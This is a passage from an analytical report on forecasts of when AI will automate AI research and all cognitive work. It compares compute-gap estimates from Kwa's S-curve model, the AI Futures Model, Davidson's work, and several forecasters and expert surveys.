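After that, AI improves itself. The main question is whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last when only taste is improving. In the team's *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together would take only 3.3 times as long as the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.7)). In the December 2025 model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. Progress from better taste alone would then slow, although growth in compute partly makes up for it. Doublings still sped up in 38 percent of the simulations.

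The August version lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress by including the time needed to train a new model before improved algorithms are useful.

The model's closest milestone to full cognitive automation is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI meets this standard if it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Davidson's threshold covers more work because it includes the thinking that goes into physical jobs, but it allows a year for preparation and does not require AI to match the best experts.

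AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. The model has no separate curves for law, design or management, and its implicit assumption is that any shortage of training data eases as algorithms improve. Lifland added some delay by hand because data might be harder to get than this assumption implies. The coding forecast uses trends in time horizons, uplift and revenue, but no comparable trend links an Automated Coder to an AI that could replace a film editor or a compliance officer.

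### The November revision

The team changed its forecasts again within three months because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured speedup factor of 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

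METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent. The whole team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which implies an Automated Coder by then. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

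This inference requires a much larger uplift than METR's trials found, because labour is only one input to research and algorithms are only one source of progress. Greenblatt's formula makes the relation explicit, with L for labour uplift and C for growth in experiment compute relative to its trend:

speed of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

speed of overall progress = ⅔ × speed of algorithmic progress + ⅓

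With C set to 1, making staff 4 times faster speeds up algorithmic progress about 2.15 times and overall AI progress about 1.75 times. Doubling the rate of overall progress requires staff to be 5.3 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated roughly 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave 12x in October.

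The simple uplift calculation gives a lower figure. If uplift depends on capability, and the ECI rose by 8 to 13 points after August, coding uplift would have grown from 2x to between 3.4x and 5.2x by November. Speeding up all of the research staff's work by that much would produce most or all of the doubling in Greenblatt's formula, but coding is only part of that work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers such uplifts implausible. By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers were 7 times faster would rather lose 91 percent of its experiment compute than lose its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only 1.3x. But this comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2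 itself provided, so total uplift must be higher. Part of the acceleration may also come from extra experiment compute, as Tadepalli had argued before. Twice the normal amount of experiment compute would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI.

The new dates vary with the method. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027, and extending self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulations that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Few simulations fit, so those that do are unusual in other ways. In the typical one, AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the rejection of agents' papers by Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers, although early results from another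 test put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research choices that can be checked. The date moves later if the simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. That evidence supports a shorter distance to automated coding more strongly than to automated research, and its support is weaker still for the rest of cognitive work. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress usually accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that a system trained for that research could quickly get the data it needs to master other fields, and METR's study did not test whether it could.

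## Kwa's model: automation as an S-shaped curve in compute

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that parameter and built a simpler model with 8, which METR (2026) published in February. The median date in Kwa's model for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032. Kwa did not state a compute gap, but his parameters imply that going from 20 to 99 percent of AI research tasks takes about 4 to 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs for all cognitive work would be at the bottom of that range.

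### The two equations

The first equation gives f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (log CS − log E_hac))

- C is compute and S is the efficiency of algorithms, so CS is the effective compute of the best AI.
- E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v is the "automation velocity", which sets how quickly the share rises as effective compute grows.
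- σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The logarithms are natural. Kwa writes that going from 50 to 73 percent takes e^(1/v) times more efficiency, or 37 times more if 1/v is 3.6, and both figures would be wrong with base-10 logarithms.

Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 100 percent. It also fits the intuition that once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in ability automates a constant fraction of what is left. Near the top of the curve, a tenfold increase in effective compute divides the share left to people by 10^v, which is between 1.7 and 4.6 for Kwa's range of v.

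The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

rate of change of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour. The model divides it by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ sets how much extra compute helps, and β sets how much harder each further improvement is to find. Better algorithms raise f, which frees more labour and improves algorithms further.

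Kwa deliberately made two conservative assumptions: AI never takes over all of the research, and extra output on automated tasks can't make up for slow work on the others.

### Parameters and forecast

| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
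| Growth of L | 2-fold a year until 2029, then 10 percent a year |
| α ÷ (α + ζ), labour's share of the research inputs | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |

Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The median run passes 99 percent automation in 2032, though METR's note gives the date as mid-year in one passage and late in the year in another. In most runs, by 2035 algorithms have become at least 1,000 times more efficient and research output has risen 300- to 3,000-fold.

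The date depends most on v and β. It stays before 2036 unless 1/v exceeds 3.6, and a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034. A commenter reran the model with no algorithmic progress and still got 99 percent automation by 2045, from growth in compute alone. When the commenter let a shortage of either labour or compute hold back research completely, the date moved by only about two years. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed curve and growth in compute.

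### Deriving the compute gap

The gap follows from the first equation, although Kwa did not derive it. The natural logarithm of f ÷ (1 − f) is the logit of f, and rearranging the equation gives

logit f = v × (ln CS − ln E_hac)

Going from a share f₁ to a share f₂ therefore raises ln CS by the difference in logits divided by v. Dividing by ln 10, about 2.30, converts this to OOMs:

OOMs = (1/v) × (logit f₂ − logit f₁) ÷ 2.30

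The logit is −1.39 at 20 percent, 2.20 at 90 percent and 4.60 at 99 percent. This gives:

20 to 90 percent: (2.20 + 1.39) ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.56, times 1.5 to 4.2, or 2.3 to 6.5 OOMs

20 to 99 percent: (4.60 + 1.39) ÷ 2.30 ≈ 2.60, times 1.5 to 4.2, or 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs

E_hac cancels out, so the gap depends only on v and the two shares. Kwa noted beside the range for 1/v that David Rein would start it at 2.1, which would raise the lower end of the second result to 5.5 OOMs.

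The same formula gives the compute still needed as of January 2026, when Kwa thought AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks.

| Starting share | OOMs to 90 percent | OOMs to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (the gap) | 2.3 to 6.5 | 3.9 to 10.9 |
| 25 percent (low estimate for January 2026) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 10.4 |
| 50 percent (high estimate for January 2026) | 1.4 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 8.4 |

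Effective compute in the model initially grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), or 1.1 OOMs. With f and 1/v in the middle of their ranges, 99 percent automation is 6.3 OOMs from the starting point. At the initial pace, that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. In Kwa's simulations, it happens about a year later, partly because compute growth slows after 2029. Effective compute should have grown by about 1 OOM by December 2026, so each remaining distance in the table should now be about 1 OOM shorter.

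In Kwa's model, a wide gap can still go with an early date, because AI has already passed the 20 percent mark and effective compute grows quickly. At a 1/v of 3.6, the gap from 20 to 99 percent is 9.4 OOMs, more than twice Davidson's, but the median date is only about 2036.

### Where to stop counting

Kwa's curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so the gap to literally full automation is infinite. Any finite figure depends on the level of automation chosen as the endpoint. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes about 1/v OOMs, as does going from 99 to 99.9 percent. Each additional "nine" therefore takes 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs, and the upper figure exceeds Davidson's entire gap.

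The AI Futures Model avoids this by setting its ceiling above 100 percent. With the default ceiling of 105 percent, AI does everything once the curve reaches 95 percent of its full height (1 ÷ 1.05). The table shows the results of both kinds of curve for Kwa's range of 1/v, including its midpoint.

| From 20 percent to | OOMs if 1/v = 1.5 | OOMs if 1/v = 2.85 | OOMs if 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
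| 90 percent, Kwa's curve | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 95 percent, Kwa's curve | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| 99 percent, Kwa's curve | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 99.9 percent, Kwa's curve | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| 100 percent, curve levelling off at 105 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| 100 percent, curve levelling off at 101 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 11.0 |

A curve that levels off at 105 percent gives almost the same gap as stopping at 95 percent on Kwa's curve, and one that levels off at 101 percent corresponds to stopping at 99 percent. Kwa called the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary, but 99 percent is no less arbitrary.

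The stopping point matters much less for the speed of research. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 10, but α is at most 0.35, so research speeds up by at most a factor of 2.2 (10^0.35). The stopping point matters a great deal for whether a company still needs its researchers, because in Kwa's model people are still the bottleneck at 99.9 percent automation.

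### Uplift and the automated share

Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, which he based on other forecasts and on asking around. Nobody counted tasks to arrive at an f of 0.25 to 0.5. The range corresponds to an uplift of between 1.33 and 2, because in this model

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

This means that uplift minus one equals f ÷ (1 − f), whose logarithm rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, Kwa's S-curve is therefore equivalent to the steady doubling of uplift minus one in the simple version of the AI Futures forecast. With Kwa's range for v, each doubling takes 0.45 to 1.3 OOMs, or 5 to 14 months at 13-fold annual growth. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of this range and would make the gap from 20 to 99 percent automation almost exactly 4 OOMs. However, Kokotajlo's figure is for coding,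 while Kwa's model covers all of AI research.

An uplift of 2 could mean that AI does half of the tasks, or that every task takes half as long but still needs a person. Researchers would report the same uplift either way, but in the second case AI has automated nothing. Even if AI takes over whole tasks, the share of tasks automated at a given uplift depends on how far AI's extra output can make up for the work left to people. Under Davidson's looser guess about such bottlenecks, an uplift of 1.33 to 2 could come from automating only 9 to 21 percent of tasks. That would put 99 percent automation about 1.5 OOMs further away with 1/v at its midpoint.

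### The exchange with Lifland

Kwa expected measurements of uplift to narrow the forecast more than time horizons could. Lifland was sceptical in a reply to the post, and Kwa answered with a rough test of the curve's slope. The AI Futures Model's website gave a median uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which by Kwa's formula meant that 37.5 percent of tasks were automated. If the share a year earlier was at most 20 percent, its logit had risen by at least 0.88 in a year. Kwa argued that this made the curve too steep to fit the latest forecast dates, such as 2049.

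The test is quite fragile. Lifland replied that the website was out of date and the median should have been 1.8. Kwa also assumed that effective compute was growing 45-fold a year, while the February model starts at 13-fold. The table gives 1/v and the gap for each combination, assuming the share was exactly 20 percent at the start of 2025.

| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Growth of effective compute in 2025 | Implied 1/v | OOMs from 20 to 99 percent | Years from 20 to 99 percent |
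|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 13-fold | 2.9 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 1.6 | 45-fold | 4.3 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| 1.8 | 13-fold | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 1.8 | 45-fold | 3.3 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

Changing the uplift by 0.2 shifts the gap by 2 to 3 OOMs. The growth rate of effective compute affects the gap even more, but it doesn't change the number of years if growth continues at the same rate. Forecasters can therefore learn something about dates from uplift data without learning how many OOMs are left.

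Lifland objected more broadly that there was very little evidence about current uplift, its trend, or whether the automated share follows a logistic curve. Lifland also thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Both thought uplift might be the better basis by the end of 2026.

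The evidence has improved less than that would require. METR's randomised trial gave no reliable figure. Kwa also suggested grading records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains such figures. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. If this success rate were the automated share, and effective compute grew 13-fold a year, 1/v would be only 0.6.

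This is too steep to apply to AI research as a whole. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave it. Different kinds of work also reach the middle of their curves at different levels of compute, so the curve for a mixture is flatter than that for one kind. Success in such tests can also overstate automation. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

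### Eight times as much code

Kwa's July calculation inferred uplift from output instead, using Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. Suppose researchers used to spend half of their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, where each doubling of code output raises research output by the same percentage, the uplift is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other research work. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers shift their time to the bottleneck. They would code only 17 percent of the time, and AI would have to make coding 23 times faster per hour for them to produce eight times as much code. If the two are easy to substitute, they would code 95 percent of the time, at 4.2 times the old speed. The uplift barely changes, from 2.75 in the first case to 3.07 in the second, because the effect of substitutability nearly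 cancels out when code output grows by a factor close to e², or about 7.4.

Kwa's calculation also undermines the February model's assumption that code cannot substitute for other work. If that were true, no amount of AI help would make it worthwhile to produce more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that some substitution is possible, or that most of the extra code is of little use. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so substitution is limited.

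The extra code is probably worth less than the old code. Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true factor could be between 1.2 and 2.6. Correcting for longer code as well lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubted that longer code explained much of the recent growth, because output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate was about 2.5.

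Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush suggested the real increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift about 1.6 by the simplest formula. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The July figure estimates how much faster researchers work, while the uplift in the February model is the equivalent increase in their number. In the AI Futures Model, the gain in speed is the square root of the gain in staff, so working 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to having 6.25 times the staff, which gives an f of 84 percent. Treating the 2.5 directly as a gain in staff gives an f of 60 percent.

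Reaching that level by mid-May implies a 1/v between 0.35 and 2.4 at 13-fold annual growth, depending on this choice and on where f stood in January. The gap from 20 to 99 percent would then be 0.9 to 6.2 OOMs. Most of this range is below Kwa's original one, which is some evidence for a steeper curve. But it compares a guess for January with an estimate for a single company, made by another method less than five months later. METR had listed no revised version of the model by mid-November, so Kwa's February ranges remain the published ones.

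### From AI research to all cognitive work

The gap derived from Kwa's model covers only AI research. In Davidson's simulation, AI that can do 20 percent of AI research can do only 6 percent of all cognitive tasks. If the curve for all cognitive work has the same slope as Kwa's, each level of automation would take 0.9 to 2.5 OOMs more compute than it does for AI research. The gap would be the same, but automating 99 percent of all cognitive work would take 3.9 to 12.9 OOMs more compute than in January 2026, instead of the 3.0 to 10.4 for AI research.

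The curve is probably flatter for paid work as a whole than for AI research, because paid work is more varied and its parts are likely to become automatable at more widely separated levels of compute. Each increase of 1 in 1/v widens the compute gap between 20 and 99 percent automation by 2.6 OOMs. Another commenter objected that the model also has no term for training data. AI companies produce much of the data they need for AI research by running experiments, but they would have to get data on medicine or management from elsewhere.

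## Whether forecasters have revised the gap or only their dates

Kwa's model combines a wide gap with an early date, so we can't infer the gap from a forecast date alone. By late 2026 many forecasters expected AI to automate research, or all cognitive work, sooner than they had a year before. None of those discussed here, including Davidson, gave a new estimate of the compute gap. They changed their estimates of how fast AI is progressing, or of how close it already is to automating AI research. People who still expect full automation in the 2040s have not estimated a wider gap either, and their dates seem to depend mainly on slower growth.

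### Davidson since 2024

In 2023 Davidson put the gap at 4 orders of magnitude and the median time to cross it at 3 years, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. His later work at Forethought, a research organisation, is about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Neither *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written with Tom Houlden, nor *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)* (2026) gives a new figure for the gap. No title in *Tom Davidson*, Forethought's list of his articles up to October 2026, mentions the gap.

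The 2025 paper starts from AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumes that computing power stays fixed and that all further progress comes from AI improving its own software. The key input is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

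They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than 3 years of normal AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than 10 years. A normal year in the paper is tenfold growth in effective compute, so 3 and 10 years of progress equal 3 and 10 OOMs. The chance of gaining 4 OOMs in a year is therefore between 20 and 60 percent.

This looks much faster than the 3 years estimated in 2023, but the two figures cover different periods. The 2023 estimate starts when AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, while the 2025 simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. It is fairer to compare the growth rate that Davidson took as normal. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in the original settings, 4 orders of magnitude take 10 years, and at tenfold growth they take 4 years.

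Two other inputs hint at the remaining distance to automated AI research, although Davidson and Houlden chose them for other purposes:

- They use 10^28 FLOP as a toy figure for training such a system. If that run took place in 2030, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year from 2020, it would count as about 6 × 10^32 effective FLOP.
- In one variant, compute grows 4,096-fold over five years and software improves by 3 OOMs before AI automates research, a total of 6.6 OOMs. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year since mid-2022, this leads to about 10^34 effective FLOP.

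Both figures are below the 10^36 that Davidson once estimated for all cognitive tasks. But he always expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so they don't show that he has lowered his estimate for full automation.

Davidson's 2026 article addresses the gap more directly, because it describes how AI would get from automating research to automating other work. He expects three phases. In the first, developers scale up AI until it matches people at AI research. In the second, AI rapidly improves its own software inside data centres, while its ability at unrelated jobs may grow much more slowly. In the third, AI companies collect data from real workplaces and train AI for thousands of occupations. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the second phase.

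This argument relies on the difference between a trained model and the method that trains it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero learning algorithm can master either game. If automated researchers found a method that needs no more data than a person does, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras. Four months of this would give AI about 300 years of experience in each job.

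Davidson concedes that nobody knows how much language model training has improved in this respect. He also expects some companies to refuse to share their data, though he thinks competition would wear down their resistance. Another possible obstacle is that some new algorithms work well only in larger training runs. If this halved r from 1.2 to 0.6, progress would slow after its initial boost instead of accelerating. The median of 1.2 already partly accounts for this problem.

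The final phase could be quick whether the gap is 4, 6 or 8 OOMs, provided that phase supplies enough progress. Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 OOMs of software improvement after AI automates research. A forecaster with these views has less reason to estimate the gap precisely, because AI would close most of it quickly whatever its size.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

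Cotra concluded in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, that the January forecast of 24-hour tasks was much too low, and raised the guess to over 100 hours. In November the best models reportedly managed tasks of about a working week, which is above the first forecast but well short of the second. If tasks get 5.3 times longer per OOM of effective compute, the revision from 24 to 100 hours corresponds to about 0.9 OOMs, or seven months of effective compute growth at 24-fold a year.

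Cotra changed the expected speed of progress on software tasks but kept the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 percent. Other forecasters had said that 10 percent seemed high, and after the Opus 4.6 result Cotra again thought it about right. Full automation still required research judgement and creativity, where AI was behind people, and seemed much more likely within three to five years.

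The post also gives a reason the remaining gap could be smaller. Several people can't usefully share the fixing of one bug, but they can divide a project that takes months. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a longer project and assign pieces to others, so no single agent would need a longer horizon. Going from 80 hours to a working year would otherwise take about 1.9 OOMs.

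Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. It would also help less with work that people can't specify in advance. The saving of 1.9 OOMs therefore applies to some software projects, not to cognitive work in general.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his dates much more. On the Limitless Podcast, he had suggested a 60 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

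The main reason was mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objected that proving theorems does not show that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that improve a measured result. Persistent work on well-defined problems is therefore more useful to them.

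Patel also cited signs that AI already does much of the research. Over the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks because experiments in AI research are expensive and noisy, and because models fell far short of people when Epoch AI asked the models to invent a training method. Spending on agents also measures how much researchers use them, not how many of the resulting ideas work.

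In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel still argued that today's models lack learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and that it is wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. He expects automated researchers to supply those abilities. His revision therefore shortens the distance to automated research and speeds up what follows, but it is compatible with full automation needing much more compute.

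Other forecasters have made similar revisions. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland, at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for automated coding earlier. The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model brought full automation forward by about a decade but left the gap at 4 orders of magnitude.

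### The longer forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, earlier than the "2045+" in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil said that most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo was over whether AI could keep improving itself for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident that it could, and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and expected AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear quickly once progress accelerated.

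Comparing medians exaggerates this disagreement about speed. If full automation would arrive by 2029 with runaway progress and in the 2040s without it, a forecaster who gives runaway progress a 55 percent chance has a median of 2029 or earlier, while one who gives it 45 percent has a median in the 2040s. Two forecasters can therefore have medians more than a decade apart even if they agree about the gap and nearly agree about the odds.

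*AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives another reason to expect a slow transition. The Industrial Revolution needed more mechanical power, but also simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and very capable AI may likewise be only one of many necessary changes. Davidson's one-year test leaves out most delays of this kind, so slow adoption can delay an economic transformation without changing the compute gap.

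Larger groups give even later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, when AGI would exist. The definition required AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

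Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80 percent likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Including the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century moves their median to the late 2050s. The milestone is also stricter than Davidson's in one way, because AI could replace an average worker without outperforming the top tenth. The forecasts are for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

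The survey cannot show that the panel revised this date, because the panel was answering the question for the first time. One repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups expected somewhat larger effects, but a change in their estimate of any of the quantities in question could explain that.

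The panel's other answers suggest that it expected progress to slow. The longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and experts expected 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months. But their median date for 8 hours was 2030, which implies that horizons would take about two and a half years or more to double after 2026. Each median may reflect different people's answers, so individual experts did not necessarily expect this slowdown. METR measured a horizon of just over 3 hours before the survey closed.

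Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the wording of a survey question alone can shift forecast dates by 10 to 15 years. In one series of surveys, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, but only to 2116. Such answers are too unstable to convert into OOMs of compute with any confidence.

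### What each date would require

None of these forecasters said how much effective compute full automation would take, so the following table is inferred from their dates. It uses two possible distances to full automation from December 2026, both based on Davidson's curve and the assumption that AI can now do 3 percent of cognitive tasks. The remaining distance is 5.3 OOMs if the gap is 4 OOMs, and 7.9 OOMs if the gap is 6.

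| Forecast, counted to the start of the year | Years left | Annual growth needed for 5.3 OOMs | Annual growth needed for 7.9 OOMs | OOMs gained at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2030 | 3.1 | 50-fold | 350-fold | 3.3 |
| Erdil, 2040 | 13.1 | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 14 |
| Superforecasters, 2047 | 20.1 | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 22 |
| Experts, 2050 | 23.1 | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 25 |

Patel's date requires growth of 50-fold a year, or 1.7 OOMs, only about a quarter more than the 1.4 OOMs of recent estimates. Even the wider gap requires less than twice that pace. Patel's standard, matching the best expert in every field, is higher than Davidson's and would add somewhat to the gap. Patel also thinks the milestone could plausibly come in 2027, which would require either 4.8 OOMs a year or a much smaller gap.

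Erdil's date fits a gap of 6 OOMs if growth slows substantially. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year until 2030 and only 3-fold a year afterwards, because companies can no longer afford ever larger training runs. It would then grow by 7.9 OOMs by mid-2039. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the same slowdown would allow full automation in 2034.

The panel's dates are harder to reconcile with these distances. The two fit only if effective compute grows less than threefold a year on average for two decades, which is slower than algorithms alone have been improving. Otherwise, either full automation is more than 20 OOMs away, or it needs something that more compute does not provide, such as data from particular workplaces or an unknown method of learning.

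### What the missed forecasts show

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with actual results. Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue had the largest errors, while those of the wider economy were fairly accurate.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
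| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

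Todd attributed the errors mostly to misjudging the speed of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This explanation doesn't require revising the estimated compute gap.

In their largest error, forecasters must have overestimated how far AI had to go as well as underestimated how fast it would progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. AI did so in September 2026, after less than 2 years instead of 29. If the researchers had been wrong only about speed, progress would have to have been about 17 times faster than they assumed.

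FrontierMath scores rose from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months. If they follow the same S-shaped curve as Kwa's model, and effective compute grew 12- to 24-fold a year, going from 20 to 99 percent on this test takes only 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute. This is evidence about the gap for one kind of work. The gap for cognitive work as a whole should be wider, because a set of mathematics problems is much more uniform than all paid work.

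Revenue is weak evidence about the gap because it comes from the lower part of the curve. By Davidson's figures, $100 billion a year is the value of only 0.2 percent of the world's tasks. Customers pay less for AI than the work is worth to them, so the true share could be higher, but it is still far from the 20 percent mark. The gap would be wider if revenue grew faster than expected because easy tasks needed less compute, while the hardest tasks needed as much as before.

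AI did far better on tests than people expected, but its effects on GDP and employment were about as small as forecast. This is only weak evidence for a wider gap, because slow adoption could produce the same result.

### Telling a narrower gap from faster growth

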